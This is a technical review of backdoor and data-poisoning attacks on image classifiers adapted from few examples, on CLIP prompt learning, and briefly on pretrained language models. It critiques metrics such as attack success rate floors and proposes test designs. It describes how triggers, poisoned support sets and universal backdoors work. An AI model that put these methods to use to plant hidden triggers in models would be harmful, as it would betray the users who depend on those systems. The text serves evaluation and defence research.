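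OpenworldAUC also works with pairs. It is the chance that, for a random seen image $x_s$ and a random unseen image $x_u$, three things are true at once:

$$P\big(g(x_s)=y_s,\;\; r(x_s)>r(x_u),\;\; h(x_u)=y_u\big)$$

Here $g$ selects from the seen names and $h$ from the unseen names. The true classes are $y_s$ and $y_u$, and $r$ is the "seen" score. For most methods, Hua and colleagues took $r$ to be the highest probability the model gives any seen name when the list includes both seen and unseen names.

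Suppose a model gives these results on six satellite pictures:

| True class | Half | "Seen" score | Right class within its half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| forest | seen | 0.9 | yes |
| highway | seen | 0.6 | yes |
| annual crop | seen | 0.4 | no |
| pasture | unseen | 0.7 | yes |
| river | unseen | 0.2 | yes |
| sea or lake | unseen | 0.1 | no |

Accuracy is 67% on each half, so H is 67%. In seven of the nine pairs of one seen and one unseen picture, the seen picture has the higher score, so AUROC is 78%. OpenworldAUC is 33% because only three pairs meet all the conditions: forest with pasture, forest with river, and highway with river. If the pasture's score dropped from 0.7 to 0.5, the pair of highway and pasture would count too, raising OpenworldAUC to 44% and leaving H at 67%.

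This model's OpenworldAUC can be at most that 44%, because the metric can't exceed the product of the two accuracies. OpenworldAUC values therefore look low and are not comparable with H.

OpenworldAUC ranks real methods differently from H. Of the 11 methods compared, PromptSRC has the highest average H (78.83%) but comes fifth on OpenworldAUC (58.21%), one place behind DeCoOp, which is eighth on H. GMoP, which Hua and colleagues developed, comes first on OpenworldAUC with 60.94%, but this is less impressive because they trained it to maximise that score.

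Hua and colleagues also prove that a high OpenworldAUC guarantees some minimum performance on unseen images, whatever the mix. If the score is $u$ and the model fails on a share $q$ of the seen images, it must succeed on at least $1-(1-u)/q$ of the unseen ones. At GMoP's score of 61%, this minimum is above zero only if the model fails on more than 39% of the seen images, so a reasonably good model is guaranteed nothing.

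Their comparison leaves out a simpler fix, which is to calculate H from accuracies measured with all the seen and unseen class names available, as Xian and colleagues did in their 2017 zero-shot benchmark. This H falls when a model mistakes an unseen animal for a seen one or for another unseen one. The proportion of seen to unseen images doesn't affect it, because accuracy is calculated separately for each group. The criticism therefore applies to the separate lists of names that prompt-learning researchers introduced, not to the harmonic mean itself.

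OpenworldAUC is still more useful than this version of H to someone who can change the threshold between "seen" and "unseen". It covers every possible threshold, so it rewards a model that ranks images well even if the model's own threshold is wrong. The user of a finished prompt gets the model's threshold as it is, and H on a single list describes that situation more directly.

### ASR with all the names on one list

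Jindal and colleagues come closest to testing ASR on a shared list by adding the target's name to the unseen names. Neither they nor Bai and colleagues report ASR with all seen and unseen names available, and there seems to be no published figure for classes that nobody used in adaptation.

An attack success rate (ASR) measured with extra class names on the list couldn't be higher than the existing ASR on the same images. Adding names doesn't change the text vectors of the others, so it can only move predictions away from the target class.

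The loss would probably be small for BadCLIP. The target nearly always beats the other seen class names on triggered pictures of seen classes, and the unseen class names on triggered pictures of unseen classes. Whether it beats both groups of names on the same picture remains untested.

The result for fixed prompts would be more interesting. When the ASR fell from 95% to 2%, both the pictures and the competing class names had changed, so either could be the cause. A tester could take the triggered pictures of seen classes and let the model choose from the full list of names. If the ASR stayed near 95%, the unseen pictures would explain the drop. If it collapsed, the unseen names would be outscoring the target even on pictures of seen classes. The test would only require running the models Bai and colleagues have already trained.

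A shared list would also make the two halves easier to compare. On EuroSAT, random guessing now picks the target class 20% of the time on the seen half and 17% on the unseen half. With all ten class names available, it would be 10% on both. A clean model's ASR floor could still differ between the halves, but not because of list length.

Results might differ in a system that first sorts each image as seen or unseen and then chooses only among the class names in that group. The target is a seen class, so the trigger would also have to get the image sorted as seen. If the "seen" score is the highest probability of any seen class, a trigger that makes the target very probable will also raise that score. DeCoOp instead trains separate detectors for this step, and it is an open question whether a trigger made for another prompt would work against them.

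### H, the worse half, or both

One alternative to H is to report only the lower of the two results. By that measure, BadCLIP's average clean accuracy (69.86%) is slightly better than plain CLIP's (69.34%), and CoOp's is far behind (63.22%). The lower result is easy to understand, and accuracy on both seen and unseen classes is at least that high. But it doesn't reflect any improvement in the higher result. A model with 70% and 95% gets the same score as one with 70% on both, while H gives them 81% and 70%.

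Very different pairs of accuracies can produce almost the same H. BadCLIP's average accuracies of 79.55% and 69.86% give an H of 74.39%, and 95% and 61% would give nearly the same value. Swapping the seen and unseen accuracies doesn't change H either, so H doesn't show which set of classes lost accuracy. This matters for a backdoored prompt, because a customer is less likely to notice a loss on the unseen classes.

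The higher H is, the less it hides. If H is 99%, neither the seen nor the unseen result can be below 98%, so readers lose little information when a paper reports only the H of a very successful attack. At the accuracies typical of these datasets, the two results can differ much more. For BadCLIP on human actions with one example per class, Bai and colleagues report clean accuracy only as an H of 70.95%, so accuracy on the seen or unseen classes could be as low as 55%.

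It is better to print both accuracies for every dataset and use H, if at all, to sort the table. Users can then apply their own weights. For example, if images are already sorted into seen and unseen groups, the average accuracies imply that CoOp is more accurate overall than CoCoOp when more than 79% of a user's images show seen classes, even though its H is about four points lower.

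## Can a class that was barely poisoned, or not at all, become the target?

A class with a single poisoned training image can become the target of a backdoor if the attacker has poisoned enough images of other classes. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports an attack success rate (ASR) of over 70% on such classes. Classes with no poisoned examples have become targets in systems that match photographs of people and in language models, though in the language models the attacker could not choose which class a trigger would hit. No published work seems to have tested either case on an image classifier adapted from a few examples.

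In BadCLIP's successful attacks on unseen classes, only the source classes were new, and its one trigger always led to the same target. Making an unseen class such as "river" the target is different, because the attacker would have to get other pictures classified as "river" without having trained the backdoor to do so. That requires a new trigger, and the model has to respond correctly to a pattern that was absent from training.

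### One poisoned image in a class

Schneider and colleagues considered an attacker who can alter some images and labels in a dataset collected from the web, but doesn't yet know which of its thousand classes will be worth attacking. Their universal backdoor has a separate trigger for each class, so the attacker can pick the target at test time. To poison a class, the attacker adds that class's trigger to a training image and gives the image that class's label.

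The most successful triggers were small black-and-white grids of 30 squares in the corner of the picture. Each grid encodes some visual features of its class, so classes that look alike have similar grids. If a model learns from poisoned images of one class what some of the squares mean, this should help it interpret the grids of related classes.

The researchers call this effect inter-class poison transferability. For two groups of classes, $A$ and $B$, with no class in common, they define it as

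$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\text{ASR}_a\uparrow\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\text{ASR}_b\uparrow$$

Here $\text{ASR}_a$ is the attack success rate when class $a$ is the target. In words, making the attack stronger on the classes in $A$ also makes it stronger on those in $B$. The overall ASR of a universal backdoor is the mean of $\text{ASR}_a$ over all target classes.

On ImageNet, the attack with related grids reached a mean ASR of 80.1% with two poisoned images per class. A comparison attack that used a random coloured grid for each class scored 0.1%, which is chance level for a thousand classes. With eight poisoned images per class, the random grids reached 100% and the related grids 95.7%. Shared features therefore help when there are few poisoned images, but slightly reduce ASR when there are many, because 30 squares are too few to give every class a distinct grid.

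To measure transfer directly, Schneider and colleagues gave 100 classes one poisoned image each and steadily increased the number in the other 900. The ASR on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. With random grids, it didn't rise at all. They then kept the total at 4,600 poisoned images and concentrated them in fewer classes:

| Classes in the heavily poisoned group | Poisoned images in each | ASR on the 100 classes with one poisoned image |
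|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 72.8% |
| 600 | 7.5 on average | 70.5% |
| 300 | 15 | 71.8% |
| 100 | 45 | 67.7% |

Spreading the poison over nine times as many classes gained the attacker only five points. The model seems to learn a general way to interpret the grids, and 100 classes are nearly enough for it to do so.

Schneider and colleagues report no run without the single poisoned image. The 100 classes were also not unseen, because the attacker used pictures of every class to design the grids and the victim trained on roughly 1,280 images per class. All the victims trained their models from scratch, and the researchers leave open whether the attack would work on a pretrained model such as CLIP that a user fine-tunes on poisoned data.

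### Does the likeness between classes matter?

The comparison with random grids doesn't settle why the attack transfers, because the related grids differ from the random ones in two ways. They are built from a shared set of black and white squares, and similar classes have similar patterns. Shuffling the related grids among the classes would remove only the second difference. If the attack still transferred, the shared squares would be enough to explain it, without any similarity between the patterns of similar classes.

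*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that similarity between classes matters. Its universal attack uses faint noise instead of visible grids, and a network computes the noise for all the classes together, with links between similar classes. With eight poisoned images per class, the ASR was 91.3% with the links and 15.1% without them. With stronger noise allowed, the difference shrank to 93.1% against 83.9%. Linking too many classes also weakened the attack, which suggests that linking similar classes works better than linking classes indiscriminately.

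Every class in these experiments had at least two poisoned images, so the results show that classes reinforce each other, but not whether the attack transfers to a class with no poisoned images. The experiments also lack an ASR floor (the attack success rate without poisoning), which matters because Lin and colleagues optimised the noise to make a clean, pretrained ResNet-18 choose the target.

The attack's main advance is that its triggers are hard to see. With two poisoned images per class, it reached 72.0%, and Lin and colleagues compare this with 0.4% for the earlier universal attack. But that figure belongs to a version that blends coloured rectangles over the whole picture. The version with corner grids had already reached 80.1% with the same number of poisoned images. (The abstract of *IU* also mentions an ASR of 91.3% alongside a poisoning rate of 0.16%, or two images per class, but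 the detailed results give that ASR for 0.62%.)

A result on CIFAR-10 suggests that the attack might be weaker in typical few-shot tests. A poisoning rate of 0.16% gave an ASR of only 23.3%, although that meant poisoning eight images per class. Lin and colleagues think that ten classes are too few to reinforce each other, and EuroSAT also has only ten. Even 23.3% overstates the attack's success, because their formula counts images of the target class, so a model that ignored the triggers would score about 10%.

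The other result is for vision transformers, the type of image encoder Bai and colleagues used in most of their experiments. On ImageNet, the ASR was 5.1% with two poisoned images per class and 75.4% with eight. Lin and colleagues computed the noise with a ResNet, so an attacker who used a transformer instead might get a higher ASR.

### A "target label" that is really the source

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a label that is absent from the backdoor training data. The team removed every caption containing the word "cat" from that data and trained a captioning model to suppress internal features associated with cats. The trained model often described a cat as a dog. (This is a different team from the Shen and colleagues who attacked masked image modelling.)

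The paper calls "cat" the target label, but in the usual terminology it is the source class, because it is the correct answer that the attack suppresses. The attacker doesn't choose "dog" as the replacement or add a trigger to the picture. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can make a model worse at recognizing a class without using examples of it, but not that an attacker can make the model label other pictures as that class.

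The researchers count an attack as successful if a clean model's caption contains "cat" and the attacked model's caption doesn't. This also counts captions that say "kitten" or leave out the animal. An automatic judge sorted the successes, and the counts imply a test set of 176 images:

| Backdoor training data | "Cat" missing from the caption | Something else named instead |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 34.1% | 31% |
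| Flickr30k | 70.5% | 61% |
| COCO | 98.9% | 72% |

The most impressive figure, 98.9%, falls by 27 points if only real substitutions count. Clean models had a success rate of 4.0% on the two Flickr datasets and zero on COCO. The COCO rate is zero by definition, because the clean COCO model's own captions determined which images were in the test.

Cats were "unseen" here only in the sense that they were absent from the backdoor data. Before planting the backdoor, Haoyu Shen and colleagues trained a helper layer to identify the features connected with each word, and they did not remove cats from the data for that stage. The attack also spread to other words absent from the backdoor data. The failure rate rose from 20% to 80% for "mouse" and from 52% to 97% for "teddy", but hardly changed for "bus". This fits the idea that related classes share features, although here the spread was an unwanted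 side effect.

### Targets with no poisoned images

The closest test of new targets comes from person re-identification, where a system searches pictures from other cameras for the person in a given photograph. The people in the test never appear in the training data. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification*, made a new trigger for each target from a reference photograph of that person. On a dataset with 751 people for training and 750 others for testing, one backdoored system listed the target among its ten best matches for 98.0% of triggered photographs. It did so for 92.8% on a second dataset.

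The trigger had to contain information about the target's appearance. When the researchers replaced that information with random noise, the ASR dropped to 1.3% at a similar poisoning rate. As with the grids on ImageNet, the model appears to have learned how to map a family of triggers to target classes.

However, the attack required poisoning about 37.5% of the training images. Sun and colleagues also define the attacker's aim as matching two photographs that carry the same trigger. An intruder can alter their own appearance or photograph, but usually not the pictures of the target already in the system. If those pictures carried the trigger during the test, the high ASR doesn't show that the intruder would match a picture of the target without the trigger.

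Backdoors can reach new targets more easily in face verification. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes a backdoor that makes one person's face match any other face, including those of users who register after training. The model doesn't need to learn anything about new users because it accepts the attacker's face regardless of which face it is compared with. A classifier with a similarly fixed rule would always choose the same class.

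An attacker can plant triggers in a language model during pretraining, before the user has chosen any labels. Fine-tuning then attaches the triggers to labels, but the attacker cannot know in advance which trigger will lead to which label. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) measures the share of labels that at least one trigger can reach. With 16 or 17 triggers, two versions of the attack reached 82% and 58% of the labels in one dataset, and coverage tended to fall as the number of labels grew.

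### What a few-shot test would have to vary

Bai and colleagues used only one target per dataset. *MTAttack* (2025), an attack on models that generate text from images, comes a little closer to testing an unseen target. It reuses a trigger with outputs the attacker did not optimise it for, such as a web link instead of a description of a person. But the attacker then fine-tunes the model on poisoned examples of the new output, so the output is no longer unseen.

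A test of new targets in prompt learning would need an attack with a different trigger for each class name. The tester could then train the backdoor on some targets, hold others back, and vary the following:

| What to vary | Possible values | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets used to train the backdoor | from one to all the seen classes | whether practice with more targets helps with new ones |
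| Poisoned examples of the new target | none, one, two or more | whether transfer needs at least one example |
| Clean examples of the new target | none or 16 | whether the class must be part of the adaptation |
| Likeness to the training targets | similar or dissimilar classes | whether shared features explain the transfer |

The tester should keep the total number of poisoned examples the same when changing the number of targets. Otherwise, a higher ASR might come from more poison. Car or scene datasets would be a better starting point than satellite images, because they have enough classes to hold back several similar and several dissimilar targets.

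If the attacker optimises a fresh trigger for "river" after delivering the prompt, success might owe nothing to the backdoor, because an attacker with access to CLIP could do the same against a clean prompt. To measure the floor, the tester should therefore let the attacker optimise a trigger against the clean model too, with the same limits on noise and computing time. Running the finished trigger on a clean model would be unfair, since the attacker made it for a different model. If a fixed rule produces the trigger, as with the grids, running the same images through both models is enough.

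Reporting only the mean ASR over targets is not enough. With two poisoned images per class, the universal attack on ImageNet had a mean ASR of about 81% and a median of 98%, yet it failed completely on at least one class. *UOR* (2023), another study of backdoors in pretrained language models, also reports the share of labels whose ASR reaches a chosen threshold. An attack that scores 100% on three new targets and 20% on two has the same mean as one that scores 68% on all five. With a threshold of 90%, the first attack covers three of the five targets and the second covers none.

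*UOR* also averages the ASR over labels, using whichever trigger works best for each label. This is reasonable if the attacker can try every trigger on the finished model, but if the attacker gets only one attempt, the tester should assign a trigger to each target before seeing the results.

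## What happens when the few examples of new classes are themselves poisoned?

Poisoning the few examples from which a model learns new classes can plant a strong backdoor, but the attacker has to know which pretrained model the user will adapt. In the main study of this threat, Liu and colleagues altered all 25 images in a user's training set, and the adapted model then assigned 89% of test images with the trigger to the target class. The rate for a clean model was already 19%, and the attack lowered clean accuracy by six points.

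### Support sets, query sets and episodes

Most research on few-shot learning outside prompt learning uses episodic tests. Researchers pretrain a model on one large set of classes and then give it many small tasks, called episodes, built from other classes. In a 5-way 5-shot episode, the model receives five labelled images from each of five new classes. These 25 images are the support set. After adapting to them, the model classifies a query set of other images from the same five classes.

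Liu and colleagues used miniImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small images each. They pretrained on 64 classes, used 16 to choose the best version of each model, and drew the test tasks from the other 20. They averaged their results over 600 random episodes and repeated the test five times. Using many random episodes averages out the effect of which five classes appear together, which repeated runs on a fixed split cannot do.

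The classes in an episode are new to the pretrained model, but the attacker has examples of all five and the model adapts to those examples, so they count as seen classes in prompt-learning terms. By contrast, CLIP's pretraining data probably included Bai and colleagues' unseen classes, but the attacker had no examples of them. A high attack success rate (ASR) in an episodic test therefore does not show that a backdoor works on classes for which the attacker has no images.

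The study covers three main learners, which adapt in different ways. Baseline++ trains a new final layer on the support set. MAML practises on simulated tasks during pretraining, so that a few training steps are enough to learn a new one. ProtoNet does no training on the support set at all. It averages the image vectors $g(x)$ of the $K$ examples of each class $c$ into a prototype,

$$e_c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i^c)$$

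and assigns each query image to the class with the nearest prototype.

### Seven older attacks and one made for small support sets

Liu and colleagues tested seven existing attacks and their own, the Few-shot Learning Backdoor Attack (FLBA). BadNets, Blended, Refool and WaNet mislabel some of the support images, while the others leave every label correct. Three of the existing attacks need a trained classifier, so they could not run against ProtoNet.

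| Attack | ASR, Baseline++ | ASR, MAML | ASR, ProtoNet | ACC, Baseline++ | ACC, MAML | ACC, ProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 19.2% | 18.1% | 17.3% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| FLBA | 89.1% | 81.2% | 60.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% | 61.6% |
| Refool | 69.8% | 50.4% | 17.1% | 65.3% | 54.1% | 51.1% |
| WaNet | 59.7% | 44.0% | 20.7% | 46.2% | 54.0% | 26.3% |
| Blended | 52.3% | 65.6% | 21.1% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 50.5% |
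| BadNets | 36.2% | 50.4% | 20.6% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| TUAP | 34.8% | 77.1% | – | 64.9% | 58.6% | – |
| HTBA | 26.8% | 21.7% | – | 59.3% | 56.5% | – |
| Label-Consistent | 14.5% | 26.4% | – | 55.1% | 62.3% | – |

FLBA's trigger is a small patch, optimised to move an image's vector as far as possible from its normal position. The attacker poisons the support set with noise too faint to see, rather than with the patch. This noise moves the vectors of the target class toward those of triggered images and the vectors of the other four classes away from them.

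FLBA has the highest ASR on every learner, but its lead varies. On MAML, TUAP comes within about four points of FLBA but lowers accuracy more. On Baseline++, Refool reaches almost 70% ASR and lowers accuracy about as little as FLBA. ProtoNet is the only learner on which all the older attacks fail outright. The comparison also favours FLBA because it alters every support image and uses a trigger made for the user's own pretrained model, while a BadNets trigger is a fixed pattern that needs no knowledge of the model.

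Clean accuracy falls more than the paper's description suggests. FLBA lowers it by 1.6 points on MAML, 5.9 on Baseline++ and 8.3 on ProtoNet. Liu and colleagues then tried six other learners, where the ASR ranged from 60.4% to 87.3%. Four of the six lost more than 11 points of clean accuracy, including LEO, which fell from 69.3% to 53.9%, though the paper describes the accuracy as good.

Even so, a user might not notice the loss in accuracy. A user with only 25 labelled images has none to spare for testing. If they labelled another 50 for a test, a model with a true accuracy of 65% would score below 58% or above 72% about one time in three, so a six-point loss would be hard to tell from chance.

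### A floor of about one in five

The clean models' rates, between 17% and 19%, are the ASR floors for these tasks. For the six other learners the floors lie between 19.7% and 21.1%. Correcting for the floor, as with the earlier attacks, changes the weak results most:

| Attack and learner | ASR | Floor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLBA on Baseline++ | 89.1% | 19.2% | 87% |
| FLBA on ProtoNet | 60.1% | 17.3% | 52% |
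| BadNets on Baseline++ | 36.2% | 19.2% | 21% |
| BadNets on ProtoNet | 20.6% | 17.3% | 4% |
| Label-Consistent on Baseline++ | 14.5% | 19.2% | −6% |

BadNets therefore did almost nothing to ProtoNet except lower its accuracy by 20 points.

The floor should be near 20% if the tester counts every query image. If the trigger has no connection with the target class, then over many random episodes the triggered images are equally likely to be assigned to any of the five classes, so the target gets a fifth of them on average.

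If the tester leaves out images of the target class, the expected floor is $(1-a)/4$, where $a$ is the clean model's accuracy on triggered images. A trigger that hardly disturbs Baseline++ would leave $a$ at about 71% and give a floor of 7%. A trigger that hides the image's content would reduce $a$ to 20% and give a floor of 20%.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether they counted images of the target class, or which attack's trigger they used on the clean models. Either they counted the target class or the trigger was very disruptive. A disruptive trigger is quite possible, since FLBA's is designed to push image vectors far from their usual positions. If that is the explanation, the floor for a milder trigger such as the BadNets patch might be much lower than 17%.

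The conclusion about BadNets on ProtoNet still holds despite this doubt. The poisoned model classifies 49.9% of clean images correctly, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would assign 12.5% of images from the other classes to the target without any trigger. The backdoor would then have added at most about eight points to the ASR. With WaNet, accuracy is lower, and the same calculation gives 18.4%, compared with a reported ASR of 20.7%.

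TUAP is harder to judge because its trigger is an optimised adversarial pattern, which might fool a clean model far more than 18% of the time. *BackWeak* (2025), a study of backdoors that pass from one model to another during training, handles such cases better by counting only images from outside the target class and testing each attack's trigger alone on clean models. Doing the same for TUAP would show how much of its 77.1% on MAML comes from a backdoor.

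### Why small support sets resist ordinary attacks

Mislabelling one image per class poisons 20% of the support set. For attacks that keep the correct labels, Liu and colleagues use "20%" to mean poisoning one image of the target class, which is 4% of the support set. Their plot of results against poisoning rate therefore shows quite different amounts of poison as the same rate.

They trace the older attacks' failures to the pretrained model, which gives a triggered picture nearly the same vector as the clean one. With so few images, the adapted model then overfits either the ordinary features or the trigger. A trigger that moves the vector far is easier to separate from the ordinary features, so the model can learn both.

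As evidence, they plotted the vectors of clean and triggered images in two dimensions. BadNets images lay closest to the clean ones, and FLBA images well apart. Such plots can distort distances, so an experiment with trigger size is more convincing. When the patch grew from 6 to 26 pixels across, on images 84 pixels wide, the ASR of BadNets rose only from 33.3% to 37.8%, while FLBA's rose from 36.6% to 99.1%. A larger trigger therefore helps very little unless it also changes how the model represents the image.

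For ProtoNet there is a simpler explanation. If one of the target's five examples is a triggered image with vector $z$, and the other four have the average $\bar e$, the prototype becomes

$$e'=\tfrac{4}{5}\,\bar e+\tfrac{1}{5}\,z$$

The prototype moves only a fifth of the way toward the triggered image. The network still represents a wolf with a sticker mostly as a wolf, so the wolf prototype is probably still the nearest. But mislabelled images do shift the prototypes, which would explain why accuracy drops so far without any gain for the attacker.

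FLBA reduces the trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy but doesn't remove it. Two settings control how close the altered images stay to their original vectors. Across the values tested on Baseline++, ASR rose from 82.1% to 94.4% while clean accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.1%. The paper gives 1.5 as the initial value of both settings, but its main result (89.1% ASR and 65.5% clean accuracy) appears only with one of them at 2. With both at 1.5, the results are 92.7% and 64.2%. A fair comparison with the older attacks would compare ASRs at the same clean accuracy.

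Altering fewer of the images gave a surprising result:

| Altered images | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| target class only | 54.0% | 67.1% |
| the other four classes only | 73.8% | 69.4% |
| all five classes | 89.1% | 65.5% |

The backdoor was stronger when the attacker poisoned the examples of the other four classes and left the target's clean than when the attacker poisoned only the target's examples, and it lowered accuracy by just two points. The classifier probably learns from the altered images that the trigger's features don't belong to those four classes, which leaves the target as the only remaining option. This differs from a backdoor that spreads to a new target, because the attacker chose the target in advance and altered the other classes' images to suit it.

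FLBA reached an ASR of 77.1% even with one image per class, and the ASR stopped rising at about 15 images per class. An attack that mislabels images can hardly work with one example per class, because it would have to replace the class's only correct example.

Altering all the examples also defeats one kind of protection. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes a few-shot classifier with a mathematical guarantee against poisoning. For each class, the classifier measures the distance from the query image to every example, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. This works only while most of a class's examples are clean, so with five examples it can tolerate at most two poisoned ones.

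### The attacker has to know the pretrained model

Liu and colleagues tested whether the attack works when the attacker and user have different pretrained models. They made poisoned support sets for one of three networks and gave them to a user with another. The ASR averaged about 20%, no better than the floor. Support sets made for several networks at once reached just over 40%, or about 25% after correction.

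An earlier study with a different goal met the same obstacle. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) altered support images to lower a model's overall accuracy, without a trigger or a target class. When they knew the model, poisoning 20% of the examples greatly reduced its accuracy. When the user's model was a slightly different network trained on the same data, the coordinated poison images did no better than ordinary adversarial examples placed in the support set.

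Their way of testing is worth copying because it shows how much of the attack depends on particular test pictures. They optimised the poison with one query set, then measured its effect on up to 50 others that shared no images with it. *Backdoor poisoning attacks against few-shot classifiers based on meta-learning* (Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki, 2023) then showed that poisoned support sets can plant a true backdoor in MAML.

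An attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how many users share a pretrained model. If most people adapt one of a few public models, the attacker will often guess the right one. Someone who uses an uncommon or private model is much safer from this particular attack.

### Clean examples, poisoned model

The reverse case is a user with clean examples who starts from a model that someone else has poisoned. *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri, 2020) studies four participants who jointly train a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. One participant sends a single poisoned update, amplified so that the other participants' updates don't outweigh it. On mini-ImageNet, the attacker wants the model to classify pictures of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, as "arctic fox" when they contain the trigger. The paper also uses Omniglot, a dataset of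 handwritten characters.

| Measurement | Omniglot | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the attacker's own images | 78% | 74% |
| ASR on new images of the same source classes | 77% | 55% |
| The same, after 50 or 100 further rounds of honest training | 50% | 48% |
| Clean accuracy on other classes, before the attack | over 99% | over 60% |
| Clean accuracy on other classes, after the attack | over 98% | 50% |

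The backdoor survived a great deal of honest training, and also survived when users adapted the model on clean examples for ten times as long as usual. After this longer adaptation, the ASR fell by at most about ten points on Omniglot, and on mini-ImageNet it stayed near 50% on new images if the users had no examples of yawls. However, the mini-ImageNet attack was far from stealthy, because it lowered accuracy on other classes by about ten points.

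The new images that Chen and colleagues call a validation set show the same source classes the attacker used, and they never tried the trigger on images of other classes. The target class must also be among the user's five classes.

This experiment shows that the floor depends on whether the true class is one of the model's options. A clean model that sees a yawl when "yawl" isn't one of its five options has to choose a wrong class, and Chen and colleagues take 20% as the rate for random assignment. When "yawl" was an option and the model had clean examples of it, the rate before the attack was about 10%. Adding those examples reduced the ASR on new images by 18 points, from 50% to 32%. After correcting for the two floors, the ASR fell by about 13 points, from 38% to 24%, so part of the apparent protection comes from the lower floor.

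Recent studies have moved to related problems, and none seems to have repeated the tests by Liu and colleagues with classes hidden from the attacker. *BAPFL* (2025) attacks federated systems that share prototypes, which use the kind of classifier that best resisted the older attacks. It makes a separate trigger for each possible target and reports an ASR 35% to 75% higher than traditional attacks. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) uses meta-learning to plant several backdoors in a speech classifier, rather than attacking a meta-learning system.

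### Hiding some classes from the attacker

To test an attack on classes the attacker has not seen, a tester could split the support set between two sources. In a five-class task, the attacker would supply ten images from two classes, one of them the target, and a trusted source would supply the images for the other three. The attacker would have to make the trigger and the poison using only those ten images. The tester would then measure ASR separately on the attacker's non-target class and on the three trusted classes.

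A class might score higher because it resembles the target. To rule this out, the tester could keep the same five classes and the same target, and change which other class the attacker supplies. The tester would then test every source class both with and without the attacker having examples of it. Each run would also need a clean model, adapted to the unaltered support set and tested on the same triggered images. This takes little computing because adapting to 25 images is quick.

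The run in which Liu and colleagues altered only the target class comes fairly close. Its ASR of 54.0%, or 43% after correction, shows that a backdoor can work on source classes that have no poisoned examples. But the attacker could still have used clean images of those classes to optimise the trigger. Liu and colleagues allow either the support set or other images for that step and don't report which they used here.

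Another design would add classes after the attack. *Attack On Prompt* (2024) describes an attacker who supplies data for a single class to a model that keeps learning new ones. The attacker wants the model to assign any image with the trigger to that class, no matter when it is tested. ProtoNet would suit a small version of this test because a user can add a sixth class by averaging five clean images, without retraining. With six classes of equal size, the floor over all images would be about 17% instead of 20%, so the tester would have to remeasure it.

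The attacker could know even less. *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has the pretrained model but no images from its pretraining or from the user's task. Hu and colleagues don't plant a backdoor. They optimise one noise pattern on unrelated images and count any wrong answer as a success. An existing method that fooled ordinary classifiers 89% of the time lost at least a quarter of its success on few-shot tasks. They attribute the loss to changes in the form of the task (such as the number of classes) and in what the images show. A backdoor test should vary these separately too.

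Their own method reached 82% with one example per class and 79% with five. These figures can't be compared with FLBA's 89%, because they count any wrong answer as a success, while FLBA's counts only answers that match one target class. A five-class model guessing at random would score 80% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

The best precedent for attacking targets the attacker has never seen comes from speaker recognition. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used clicking sounds as triggers, each linked to one speaker in the training data. They tested whether a click could make an impostor pass as someone absent from training whose voice resembled the linked speaker's. A 2020 attack had relied on the same idea, with one trigger for each cluster of similar training voices, but Fortier and colleagues could not make that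 attack work on a large dataset.

The first test paired each of the 20 trained targets with the most similar new speaker. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and most ASRs were below 20%. The second test trained the backdoor on the 20 most similar pairs found among 5,994 training speakers and 1,211 new ones. Several attacks with a similarity above 0.80 succeeded more than 90% of the time, though some failed even with very similar voices. Such pairs are rare, and finding them required recordings of the new speakers, which an attacker who doesn't know the victims wouldn't have.

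An image test could follow the first of these procedures. The tester would fix the attacker's targets before sampling the user's classes, measure how similar each new class is to the nearest trained target, and report ASR against that similarity. Testing only the closest pairs would show the most an attacker could achieve, but it would greatly overstate the risk to a user with an arbitrary set of classes.

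## Do results hold on other datasets, domains and pretrained models?

BadCLIP's trigger works more reliably on other datasets than on held-out classes of the attacker's own dataset. When Bai and colleagues adapted CLIP on ImageNet, the trigger succeeded on 99.98% of test images from ten other datasets and 99.92% of images from four variants of ImageNet. Other backdoors carry over less well. The success rate of one classic attack on models that describe pictures fell from nearly 100% to 8% when the attacker's training pictures differed in style from the user's. Backdoored prompts for medical models kept most of their effect when moved from one X-ray model to another, but lost much of it when moved the other way.

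### From ImageNet to ten other datasets

Bai and colleagues adapted CLIP on ImageNet using 16 images per class, with the tench, a fish, as the target. They then tested the prompt and trigger on the other ten datasets without further training. For comparison, the last column shows their ASR on the unseen half of each dataset when the attacker had used the seen half of that same dataset.

| Test dataset | ACC, plain CLIP | ACC, clean CoCoOp | ACC, BadCLIP | ASR, adapted on ImageNet | ASR on unseen half, adapted on seen half |
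|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 93.1% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 100% | 99.23% |
| OxfordPets | 89.1% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 100% | 99.23% |
| StanfordCars | 65.2% | 65.3% | 64.2% | 100% | 99.80% |
| Flowers102 | 71.1% | 71.9% | 70.8% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Food101 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 85.2% | 100% | 98.73% |
| FGVCAircraft | 24.6% | 22.9% | 23.4% | 100% | 99.43% |
| SUN397 | 62.5% | 67.4% | 66.9% | 100% | 99.30% |
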